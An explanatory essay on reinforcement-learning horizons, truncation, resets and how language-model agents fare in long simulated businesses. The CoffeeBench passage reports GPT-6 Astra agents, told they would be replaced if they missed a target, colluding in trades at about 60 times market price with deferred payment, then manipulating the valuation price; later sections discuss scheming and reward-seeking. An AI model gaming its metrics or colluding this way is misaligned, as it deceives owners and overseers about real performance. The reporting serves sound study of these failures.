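A random ending also justifies longer repairs than a fixed ending with the same average episode length. At the start of a fixed 100-step episode, a repair is worthwhile if it takes at most 49 steps. With a random ending after 100 steps on average ($\gamma = 0.99$), the limit is 68 steps. The limit is higher because about 37% of the random episodes last longer than 100 steps, and a repair adds the most reward in those.

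Taken literally, this reading implies a very high discount factor for most equipment. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes geometric discounting as "a coarse model of a finite process lifetime". Its example, a process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.999998, or an expected life of 56 years. With hourly steps, $\gamma = 0.99$ would describe a process that lasts about four days on average.

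A fixed time limit can look random to an agent without a clock, but it doesn't act like a constant discount factor. Pardo and colleagues compare an agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode of $T$ steps with one that always leaves immediately. The first sees the episode end on one in $T$ of its visits to that state, while the second never sees it end there. The apparent risk of an ending therefore depends on the agent's behaviour and changes as the agent learns.

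### Termination and truncation

An episode can stop because the task is over, which is called termination, or because the trainer has run out of time, which is called truncation. If the shop has closed for good, no more reward can follow, so the final state is worth 0. If the trainer stops the simulation while the shop is still running, the rewards that would have followed are missing from the data. When a language-model agent reaches a cap on its number of steps, we may also need to decide whether that counts as termination or truncation.

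The distinction affects algorithms that learn by bootstrapping, which move the estimated value of a state towards a target $y$. For a task that really does end at a known time, Pardo and colleagues add the number of remaining steps, $n$, to the agent's input and use

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at every ending,}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s',\,n-1) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\hat v$ the current value estimate. For an endless task with time limits only in training, they leave out the clock and use

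$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended,}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit.}\end{cases}$$

The second method, partial-episode bootstrapping, uses the agent's own estimate of the last state's value in place of the rewards that would have followed the cut-off.

In Patch or repair, an algorithm that mistakes the time limit for the end of the task can greatly underestimate the value of a healthy shop. Suppose every episode starts with the fault and lasts 40 steps, the repair takes 20 steps, and $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that repairs at once spends the last 20 steps in a healthy shop, so one in 20 of its visits to that state ends at the time limit. With the mistake, the estimated value settles where $v = 2 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{19}{20}\,v$, which gives 33.6. The correct equation is $v = 2 + 0.99\,v$, which gives 200.

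| How the algorithm treats the time limit | Healthy shop | Repair at once | Always patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the end of the task | 33.6 | 27.5 | **28.8** |
| As truncation | 200 | **163.6** | 100 |

Both rows use the same episodes, but only the second method ranks the policies correctly. Therefore, 40-step episodes prevent the agent from learning the repair only if its algorithm assumes that nothing follows the cut-off.

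The update needs only one transition at a time, so episodes can be shorter than the repair, as long as some start halfway through it and others start in a healthy shop. Pardo and colleagues tested this on a small grid where one goal earned 50 points, another earned 20, and each move lost 1. Episodes lasted three steps and started on random squares. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent learned always to head for the 50-point goal, although an episode could end before it got there. The standard agent headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to reach it.

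The results on simulated robots are more striking. The one-legged robot, trained in episodes of only 200 steps, kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent that bootstrapped at time limits reached far more targets than the standard agent. The method also made it safer to reuse old data. Timeouts become more or less frequent as an agent's behaviour changes, so old records of them distort what an algorithm learns if it treats them as real endings. In a grid where a large store of past experience had severely slowed learning, the store's size made almost no difference once the agent bootstrapped at time limits.

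This is good evidence that short episodes can produce behaviour that continues far beyond them. The million steps of hopping are stronger evidence than the same robot's learning curves, which show discounted scores and so depend almost entirely on the first 500 steps. But hopping is a cycle, so 200 steps contain many hops and the robot's millionth step looks much like its hundredth. A shop whose disk fills up over three weeks is different, because if no eight-hour episode begins with a nearly full disk, the agent has no experience from which to estimate that state's value.

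Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable predictions, and they recommend varying the starting states so that the agent sees enough of them. The designer then has to know which states matter. The method also keeps the discount, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent still rejects the 1,000-step repair, even with a perfect estimate at the cut-off.

### What an ending is worth

Discounting can also cause trouble in tasks that do end. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where designers train with a discount but care about the undiscounted total. In its example, an agent can circle between two states or leave from the second. Moving from the first state to the second gives a reward of −1, moving back gives $\gamma$, and leaving gives −1. Each lap lowers the total by $1-\gamma$,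 so circling forever has a total of minus infinity, while going to the second state and leaving has a total of −2. Yet from the first state, circling has a discounted value of −1 and leaving has one of $-1-\gamma$, so the best discounted policy is to circle forever, which gives the worst total.

Yin and colleagues conclude that raising $\gamma$ may not help when states recur in cycles. Their example supports this only because the reward for going back equals $\gamma$, so changing the discount also changes the environment. If that reward stays at 0.99, the agent leaves the loop once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.9967, as expected from Blackwell's theorem. Yin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss from discounting. One of its terms, which training cannot reduce, is proportional to $L_{\max}(1-\gamma)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest possible run. With an endless loop,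 $L_{\max}$ is infinite, so the bound puts no limit on the loss.

Their first remedy is to assign the final state a value other than 0. In the loop example, a value of $2/\gamma$ makes leaving the best choice. They also show that the choice of value can reverse an agent's aim. In a deterministic environment where every step earns the same positive reward $r$, longer runs earn more total reward. The discounted return also favors longer runs if the final state is worth less than $r/(1-\gamma)$, but favors shorter runs if it is worth more. They tested this on balancing a pole on a cart, with a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, which puts the threshold at 100. An actor-critic agent kept the pole up for the full 500 steps when the final state was worth 0, but dropped it within ten steps when it was worth 100.1.

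A shop agent that earns a reward of 1 for each minute the shop is open would likewise have a reason to close it if training assigned the closed state a value above 100. Bootstrapping at a time limit carries a similar risk, because overestimating the value of a rarely visited state can draw the agent towards it.

For larger problems, Yin and colleagues adjust the rewards in recorded runs so that runs with a higher total reward also have a higher discounted sum. This improved results at $\gamma = 0.99$ on simulated walking robots with runs of up to 8,000 steps. However, their total only counts rewards up to the cut-off, so the adjustment suits a long task better than an endless one.

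### What a fresh start hides

Resets let an agent make the same fatal mistake thousands of times and lose only the rest of an episode each time. Suppose the shop agent can run its safety checks and earn 1 per step, or skip them and earn 1.1. Each step without the checks has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing the customer data, after which the shop earns nothing. In 100-step episodes, the agent earns an average of 104.7 per episode if it always skips the checks and 100 if it always runs them. Without resets, an agent that always skips the checks is certain to lose the data eventually, so its long-run average is 0 per step, compared with 1 if it always runs them.

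In episodes of 195 steps or more, running the checks earns more than skipping them. Treating the time limit as truncation does not by itself make running them the better choice, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ skipping the checks is still worth 100.1 and running them 100. The algorithm values the lost data correctly, but the loss comes so late that, after discounting, it is smaller than the gain from skipping.

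Resets are also much more common in research than in most workplaces. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that standard setups reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, which for a robot is every few seconds or minutes. They consider one intervention every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps more realistic. Their benchmark tests both agents that will later start from fresh conditions and agents that have to perform well while they learn. Standard methods and methods designed to work without resets both struggled as resets became rarer, often because the agents got stuck in one part of the environment.

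One approach, proposed in *Leave no Trace* (2017), is to train a second policy alongside the first, whose task is to return the system to its starting conditions. In the shop, this policy could restore the database from a backup. But no policy can restore records once the only copy is gone, or make a robot arm retrieve an object it has pushed out of reach.

Resets can help learning even where every mistake is reversible. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* compared five simulated-robot tasks without resets to versions with rare, random resets. For an algorithm called SAC, the resets improved performance relative to a random policy by 150% on a four-legged walker, 201% on a robot learning to stand up and 1,384% on a swimming robot. They made little difference to SAC on the two tasks that involved reaching for or pushing an object.

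Resets helped in the standing-up and swimming tasks for different reasons. In a run with another algorithm, the robot that had to stand up stayed near the ground for long periods, and a reset moved it out of that position. The swimmer slowly turned until one of its angles reached −50 radians, about eight full turns, so its network kept receiving new input values. When the researchers rewrote the angle so that full turns no longer counted, SAC improved by 1,027% without any resets, which shows that a better description of the state can sometimes replace them.

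The researchers left the one-legged robot out of this comparison because it can't get up after a fall. In such an environment, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy from a single uninterrupted run, since the agent may fall before it has learned to stay upright.

An agent's behavior also depends on whether it counts the rewards that follow a reset. In a second comparison, the simulation reset a robot whenever it fell or flipped over. Some agents maximized only the rewards up to that point, while others also counted later rewards, with a penalty of 10 per reset. In a test of 10,000 steps on a humanoid robot, SAC agents that ignored later rewards earned 6.2 per step and fell about once. Those that counted them earned 8.0 per step and fell about 164 times, with each fall reducing their total reward only slightly. In another experiment, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 reduced falls from 215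 to about two, with almost no change in the reward per step before penalties.

An episode that ends at a failure can therefore prepare an agent better for an endless task than one that continues. If the trainers restore lost customer data and keep counting the shop's income, the agent learns that losing data has little effect on its reward. To teach it that the loss is permanent, they should treat the loss as termination, with no later reward, even though they will restore the data for the next episode. They should treat a time limit as truncation.

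### Learning in a single life

Kazemi and colleagues show that an agent can learn some never-ending goals without resets if both the goal and the environment allow it to recover from any finite number of mistakes.

The goals are the absolute liveness goals discussed earlier, such as "never stop making backups". An achievable goal is an absolute liveness goal exactly when putting F ("eventually") in front of it leaves its meaning unchanged. Kazemi and colleagues point out that putting F in front of any other achievable goal turns it into an absolute liveness goal, but this can greatly change its meaning. For example, "never lose customer data" becomes "from some moment on, never lose customer data", which permits any finite number of losses.

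The method rewards accepting transitions and lets the agent reset the automaton's memory, but not the shop, at a penalty. In a communicating environment, the agent can then reach any combined state again by returning the shop to its starting state, resetting the automaton and continuing from there. Differential Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the average reward along with the values of actions, needs this property to learn from one uninterrupted run.

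The proof that the best average reward also satisfies the goal is short:

1. Suppose a policy without memory, beyond the automaton's, uses the reset on a fraction $p$ of steps in the long run, with a penalty $C$ each time. Its average reward is at most $(1-p) - pC$, which is negative if $C$ is large enough.
2. A policy that eventually stops using resets has an average of at least 0, so the best policy must be of this kind.
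3. If the best average is positive, the agent keeps taking accepting transitions forever after its last reset. Whatever happened earlier is a finite stretch at the start, which cannot violate the goal.
4. If the best average is 0, no accepting transition is within reach, so no policy can satisfy the goal.

Kazemi and colleagues extend the result to weakly communicating environments, but they also require that a run that achieves the goal still achieves it after any finite beginning is removed. "Never stop making backups" meets this condition, but "finish the move" doesn't, because the move may have been finished only in the part that was removed.

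An owner may also want the highest income possible from a policy that never stops making backups. The best such policy may make backups ever more rarely, which takes unlimited memory. Kazemi and colleagues' method uses finite memory and gets as close to that income as the owner likes. At each step, the machine has a small chance of switching to a second mode, in which the agent receives an extra penalty at every step until it takes an accepting transition. The smaller the chance, the less income the agent gives up. On seven small test problems, the learned policies satisfied their goals with probability 1 and had nearly the best possible average reward.

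The main experiment compared the method with the schemes of Hahn and Bozkurt, all without resets. For each method and task, Kazemi and colleagues drew 200 random combinations of settings, such as learning rates and discount factors, and trained for 10 million steps with each. On many tasks, none of the 200 combinations produced a successful policy for the older schemes. With the new method, some combinations on every task produced a policy that satisfied the goal with probability 1, though others failed. The researchers had chosen the ranges to include settings that worked for the older schemes with resets, so a poor choice of ranges is unlikely to explain the difference.

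They then let the older schemes use resets and tuned all three methods by hand. The table gives the training times in seconds for five of the ten tasks.

| Task | Combined states | Kazemi, no resets | Hahn, with resets | Bozkurt, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | **0.99** | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | **0.62** | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | **7.09** | 12.56 |
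| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | **3.09** |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | **2.33** |

At least one of the two older schemes was faster than the new method on six of the ten tasks, and both were faster on the two largest. Resets are therefore still useful when available, but the new method has the advantage of not depending on them.

All these tasks are small enough for a table with an entry for every pair of combined state and action, and Kazemi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. They also chose communicating environments, in which the agent can recover from anything it does. If a shop's agent can destroy the only copy of the customer records, its environment is not communicating, so neither the proof nor the experiments apply.

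## Language-model agents trained on finite tasks

A language-model agent reads its instructions and the record so far, writes some reasoning and a command, and gets the result. An owner who wants an agent to look after a shop for years would probably use one of these, but the published training methods below all use tasks that end.

### What the training rewards

*Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance, spells out a common set-up. Each step is one round of reasoning followed by an action. The last step earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, every other step earns 0, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The expected return is therefore the probability of success.

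Training runs, called rollouts, also have a cap on turns, hours or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, the state is the sequence of tokens so far and the action is the next token. If the model reaches the cap before finishing, a program checks whatever it has written. The caps in the main experiments ranged from 786 to 4,096 tokens.

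Many of these methods don't use a critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) runs the model several times on the same task, subtracts the group's average score from each run's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight runs succeed, each success gets 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update then makes all the actions in a run more or less likely, depending on that run's value. If all eight runs fail, each gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

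A training method can discount rewards in one calculation and not in another. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *BLPO*, leave the return of a whole run undiscounted, but they discount later rewards when comparing individual actions within it, to reduce the influence of feedback that comes many actions later. The description "trained without discounting" can therefore be as imprecise as "trained with γ = 0.99".

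### Which earlier results carry over

With γ = 1, the effective horizon no longer limits the agent, but the cap does. The agent gains nothing by preventing an outage that would come after the cap. Because the agent sees its whole history, it can count its steps and, if it knows the cap, work out how many remain.

"Succeed before the cap" is a finitary goal, so a PAC algorithm exists for it by the theorem of Yang and colleagues. This guarantee is of little practical use when the states are token sequences, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ different sequences of 1,000 tokens.

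Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping at time limits, but this is harder to apply to language-model agents when the training method has no critic, and so no value estimate to stand in for the rewards after the cut-off. Such a method scores an unfinished run as it stands, which treats every cut-off as the end of the task. This is reasonable when the task is to fix a bug, but not when it is to run a shop that stays open after the run ends. A trainer could partly compensate by also scoring the condition the agent leaves the shop in.

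The theorems about optimal policies are much less informative about language models, because they concern one environment at a time. A language model starts with extensive knowledge from text, trains on many tasks, and then works on others. It might start a long repair even if its training episodes were too short to reward one, because its training text covered maintenance and it was told to keep the shop reliable. It might also carry over a habit of declaring the job done. The theorems can't be used to predict either behavior, and which goals a model acquires in training is a separate question.

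Background knowledge also weakens one premise of the impossibility theorems, that the learner has no information about how likely rare events are. A model trained on text about security certificates has learned that they expire. But what it learned may be wrong for this shop, so background knowledge does not restore a guarantee.

### Why training starts with short tasks

When only the final outcome earns a reward, long tasks give very little to learn from. If a model solves each problem in a dependent series 80% of the time, it succeeds in about one run in three with five problems, one in 87 with 20, and one in 70,000 with 50.

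Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, therefore lengthen the task in stages. They chain school-level maths problems so that each answer feeds into the next problem, and reward only the last answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. The table gives its accuracy in percent, alongside that of two alternatives that used the same amount of computation.

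| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Stages from one to five | 86.0 | **58.5** | **36.4** | **9.8** | **3.5** | **3.2** | **2.2** |

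If errors were independent, the original model's 82.8% on single problems would imply 68.5% on pairs, but it managed only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require skills of their own, such as keeping track of intermediate results. They write the probability of still being correct after problem $j$ as

$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1},$$

where $p$ is the reliability on a single problem and $\sigma_j$ the extra reliability needed at that depth. In this model, the ratio of signal to noise in an update is proportional to the number of runs times the probability of success. Training directly on chains of length $H$ then needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with $H$. With stages, the number per update grows only linearly, because the model has nearly mastered each length before it moves on.

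The columns for six to eight problems matter most here because the model never trained on chains that long. Training in stages improved accuracy at these lengths, but accuracy was already below 4%. Accuracy also rose on unrelated tests, for example from 5.1% to 10.5% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

A curriculum of this kind has no final stage when the goal never ends. To finish a 100-step chain half the time, a model can fail on at most about 0.7% of steps, and for 10,000 steps the limit is 0.007%. If every error is fatal, a model with any constant error rate above zero will eventually fail on an endless chain. In real work, an agent can recover from some errors if it can notice and correct them, but these chains do not reward that skill separately.

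### Training on tasks that take hours

Liu, Ma and colleagues (*KLong*, 2026) apply the same idea to a much larger job. Their 106-billion-parameter agent has to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, which can take about 12 hours, and another model grades its code against a detailed rubric. A run is too long for the model to read at once, so they cut it into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of each.

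The agent first learned to imitate thousands of long runs by a stronger model. Its average run grew from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. Its score on PaperBench, which tests how well agents reproduce research papers, rose from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning followed in three stages, with rollouts cut off after two, four and six hours, and the score rose to 57.3, 58.7 and then 62.6.

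Imitation therefore brought a gain of 17.3 points and reinforcement learning another 6.7. Even the two-hour rollouts helped a little on tasks that the agent had been working on for almost nine hours, so truncated training can improve longer work. It is less clear whether the longer time limits caused the later gains. If each stage starts from the previous one, as the method prescribes, the six-hour model has also had the most training. Reinforcement learning had a small effect on other tasks. The agent went from fixing 304 of 500 software bugs to fixing 314, and from solving 7 of 48 difficult terminal tasks to solving 8.

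Liu and colleagues disabled the command for ending the task during the early part of a run, so some of the agent's persistence came from the software around it.

### Discounting for shorter answers

Training can also shorten the horizon on purpose. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and leaves a separate reward for correct formatting undiscounted. For a policy that succeeds with probability $p$ and takes $L$ steps on average when it does, the discounted value near γ = 1 is approximately

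$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\bigl[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr].$$

As γ approaches 1, differences in $p$ outweigh everything else, and $L$ only breaks ties. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers.

γ must be very close to 1 for a small gain in accuracy to outweigh the discount on a longer answer. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time after 200 tokens and another is right 91% of the time after 400. The more accurate policy has the higher expected discounted reward only if $\gamma^{200}$ exceeds 0.90/0.91, which requires a γ above about 0.999945. The effective horizon is then about 18,000 tokens, 45 times the length of the longer answer.

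The paper searches for the lowest γ that doesn't reduce accuracy in training. On a set of school maths problems, one model's average answer shrank from 218 tokens to 170 while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On four sets of harder problems, answers from a larger model, Phi-4, became 33% to 43% shorter. Accuracy rose on three of the sets and fell on the fourth, from 36.9% to 35.7%. In a further experiment, lower values of γ reduced accuracy. The training also includes a penalty on rapid change, because a model can otherwise learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

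This search works because the trainer can check every answer soon after the model writes it, but nobody can check in the same way whether an agent will make backups forever. An ongoing goal is also never completed, so a preference for finishing early doesn't help an agent pursue it.

### A year in business

The best evidence on how such agents handle long-running work comes from simulated businesses. In the original Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in 2025, an agent ran one vending machine over as many as 2,000 messages. According to The Decoder, every model had runs that failed because agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the successor as lasting a simulated year and many millions of tokens.

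Three newer benchmarks report enough detail to show how agents fail. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026) has agents run up to four online stores, bargain with suppliers and avoid fraud. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao et al., 2026) simulates a single store whose products may turn out to be bad only weeks after the agent lists them. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) puts six agents in charge of coffee farms, roasters and retailers that trade with one another, and scores one roaster.

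| Benchmark | Simulated time | Models | Best average result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 365 days, five runs each | 18 | GPT-5.6 Sol: ¥1,431,425 | Starting money: ¥100,000 |
| Shi and colleagues | 365 days, three runs per set-up | 8 | Qwen3.7-Max: ¥59,460 | People: ¥217,610 |
| Sugiura and colleagues | 90 days, three runs each | 8 | Claude Sonnet 5.5: $15,925 | Simple rule-based program: $3,163 |

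The strongest agents can run a simulated business at a profit for a long time, but others do badly. Four of the 18 models in E-Commerce Bench went bankrupt in some of their runs, and three of the eight in CoffeeBench earned less than the rule-based program. The three human participants in MerchantBench had no e-commerce experience, but they earned more than three and a half times as much as the best agents.

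MerchantBench shows most clearly how agents fail over time. It gives the agent two windows per day in which to act and records how many the agent uses. With a minimal control program, Qwen3.7-Max used 68% of its windows in one quarter and only 23% by the end of the year. Some agents stopped looking for new products and only reacted to supplier problems. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the store could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 windows. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, and its range shrank from 47 products to three.

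Declining activity was common but not universal. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed almost fully active all year with the minimal program, and Kimi K2.6 became more active in the last two months with the other program. High activity also does not guarantee good results, since a rule-based program that checked the store every day earned only ¥24,480.

Failure to improve is a separate weakness. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. For 16 of the 18 models, they found no clear sign that the agent bargained the price down as the year went on. The best learner was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, from the team that built the benchmark. *RetailBench* (2026), which simulates a supermarket, also lists three recurring failures: agents lack a consistent long-term policy, gather too little evidence and make superficial decisions.

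### These businesses have a closing date

Fan and colleagues classify their benchmark as a continuing task, but they ask the agent to end the year with as much money as possible. Shi and colleagues formally define theirs as a finite-horizon problem with no reward before the end. In both of these long tasks, an agent that maximizes its score should wind the business down as the last day approaches.

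On day 282 of one MerchantBench run, an agent using Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end and stopped filling empty slots in its store, 83 days early. It corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed. Letting stock run down makes sense in the final days of a finite task, but it is bad for a shop that stays open.

CoffeeBench shows that an ending can also distort the accounts. Sugiura and colleagues saw no misconduct in the main 90-day runs. They then gave two rival roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days and told them they would be replaced if they missed it. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they sold each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price, in all three runs. The roasters agreed to pay after 90 days, long after the simulation would stop. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such deal.

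When the target was net income instead, the same trick worked because overpriced stock stayed on the books at its purchase price. Writing leftover stock down to market prices at the end cut trades at inflated prices between two GPT-6 Astra agents from three of three runs to one of three. This is a practical case of giving the final state a better value, and it had a familiar weakness, because the agents began to influence the market price used for the valuation by holding back sales to retailers before the end. A single sentence in the instructions, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, also eliminated the inflated trades.

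Running a real business comes closer to a task with no end. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, and Anthropic describes the result as close to success, with some strange failures. In a second phase, the agent got software for managing customer relationships, and the project expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss then largely disappeared. But the staff kept changing the set-up, so the improvement is not evidence that an agent left alone gets better over time.

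People also remain part of these businesses. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in offices, and the agents could ask the company for help with orders and restocking, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The business has since grown to include AI-run stores and cafes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) describes turning the records of such businesses into repeatable tests, which would allow comparisons that a single real shop does not.

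### Why success on long tasks is a different measure

The evaluation group METR summarizes an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The agent may spend minutes on a task that would take a person a day, and it starts each task afresh.

Suppose an agent completes a day's work in the shop correctly 99% of the time. If a single bad day destroys the customer data for good, the agent's chance of getting through a year without losing the data is $0.99^{365}$, or about 2.6%. If the agent can repair the damage the next morning, the shop may be in good order on 99% of days for as long as it runs. The score on day-long tasks is the same in both cases because it doesn't measure what happens after a failure.

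Fan and colleagues make the related point that tests that end once the agent meets the goal do not show whether it can recover from unexpected failures over hundreds of subtasks or use its experience later. In software maintenance, for example, the widely used SWE-bench checks whether a bug fix passes the project's tests. A fix that passes gets the same score even if it makes every change in the following year harder. Ongoing work also requires the agent to notice that something needs doing when nobody has set it a task, and several agents in MerchantBench fell short at this.

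Even a ten-year time horizon would describe tasks that end. A longer horizon is still good news for the shop owner, since an agent that cannot complete a day's work will not manage a year of it.

### Is the training horizon to blame?

Training only on short tasks could explain why an agent begins to neglect its shop after three months, but there is some evidence for other explanations.

Limited memory is the most obvious alternative explanation. In E-Commerce Bench, the software deletes the oldest exchanges whenever the record passes 120,000 tokens, and the agent can keep only 20 notes. *YC-Bench* (2026), a simulated start-up, shows the agent only the last 20 turns, so an agent that fails to write down which clients are dishonest will be cheated again. Forgetting alone can explain such a mistake, regardless of how long the training tasks were.

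The software around the model also matters. Shi and colleagues ran each model with the minimal control program and with Hermes, which adds memory, planning, code execution and reusable skills. Average final assets were 53% higher with Hermes, and seven of the eight models did better. Training cannot explain this difference, because the models were the same. But Hermes did not reliably prevent activity from fading. The share of windows used in the least active 30 days rose for five models and fell for three, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which dropped from 99% to 66%.

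A larger memory does not remove the differences between models either. Sugiura and colleagues gave every model room for a million tokens, and average results still ranged from a loss of $210 to a profit of $15,925. The two models with the highest averages wrote scripts to handle routine work. When the researchers reduced the amount of reasoning, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 stopped writing scripts and their income fell sharply, again without any change in training.

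Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tries to separate the effects of the number of steps and the length of the record. Across nine models, success fell as tasks grew longer, and it fell faster when the software shortened the record. Mittal concludes that the number of steps is the cause, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, that agents do worse when they lose information they need. The models were small or old, and the tasks were artificial. The projections to longer tasks are also unreliable. Mittal's formula raises the reliability per step, 0.61, to the power of the number of steps. This gives 2% for eight steps, but the paper reports 42%.

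In KLong, imitating long runs made the agent work for more than six times as many turns. This supports the idea that agents learn from training how long to keep going, although it concerns the length of the examples, not the reward horizon. None of the business benchmarks varies the training horizon, so their results cannot show how much of the decline it causes. The evidence that memory and the surrounding software contribute to the decline is stronger so far, because researchers have changed them while keeping the model fixed.

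A direct test would start from one model and train three versions of it in the same simulated shop, with the same number of tokens and the same reward for each day of good service:

- one with one-day rollouts that always begin in a new shop;
- one with one-day rollouts that begin at random points in the shop's first year, with its disks partly full and its certificates ageing;
- one with 30-day rollouts.

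Each version would then run a shop for a year without a known closing date, once with a large memory and once with a small one. If the 30-day version lasts longer than both others at either memory size, the length of the rollouts matters. If the second version does as well as the 30-day version, the first merely lacked experience of older shops. If all three decline together with the small memory but not with the large one, the training horizon is not the problem.

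An easier check works on existing agents. On day 200, the researchers could copy the shop and give the copy to a fresh instance of the same model, with the same notes but none of the earlier conversation. If the fresh instance is active while the old one stays idle, the earlier conversation caused the idleness, since both instances have had the same training.

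## Does a short training horizon limit what an agent wants?

If an agent lets its shop decline after three months, it may lack the memory or skill to do better, or it may never have had the shop's long-run condition as a goal. What an agent wants is the set of outcomes it will steer towards in situations its training did not cover. The training objective, by contrast, is a formula that determines how each run changes the agent's network. The formula covers a limited period, but the goal the agent learns may cover a shorter or longer one.

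An agent's goal can also differ from its training objective in other ways. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how agents trained on more than 100 sequences of tasks behaved in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as a driving factor in how such agents generalize.

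### The argument for indifference

Suppose the shop agent trains in eight-hour episodes and starts each one with a fresh shop. There is a simple argument that it will not care about anything later:

1. Only outcomes within the episode affect the reward.
2. Training selects for what earns reward.
3. So outcomes after the episode do not matter to the trained agent.

Both premises need qualifying, and the conclusion doesn't follow even if they are true. If the conclusion were true, it would be a problem for an owner who wants the shop to run for years, but it would reassure anyone who worries about AI systems with long-range plans of their own.

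### Where does the episode end?

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit the trainer has chosen, such as a day in the shop or a game of chess. The incentivized episode is the period over which an action's consequences influence the updates, so that an agent that ignores them loses reward. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode lasts at most six months, so training cannot penalize an agent for ignoring the year five trillion. But the incentivized episode can be longer than the intuitive one.

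Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its past self. Suppose the agent runs a shop and can tidy up at each step, which lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. An agent that always tidies averages 0 per step, and one that never does averages −0.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0, only the current reward counts, so the agent should never tidy.

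As expected, an ordinary learner with γ = 0 did not tidy. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner still had γ = 0, but many now tidied, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

They suggest two reasons. First, the outer loop, which chooses among learners, can favor behavior that increases reward over more than one step. Second, a learner that tidies now probably also tidied one step ago, so it is already benefiting when the outer loop compares scores. This correlation would explain why tidying appeared even when the outer loop acted after every step. Q-learning can pick up the same correlation without an outer loop. In three of five runs with γ = 0, it kept tidying about 80–90% of the time.

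Moving the learners between copies of the environment largely solved the problem, because each learner's tidying then benefited whichever learner came next. Some tidying remained when populations were small and replacement happened at every step, up to 20% of the time with ten learners. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where an algorithm's recommendations changed what readers liked. There, population-based training made readers' interests drift faster and further.

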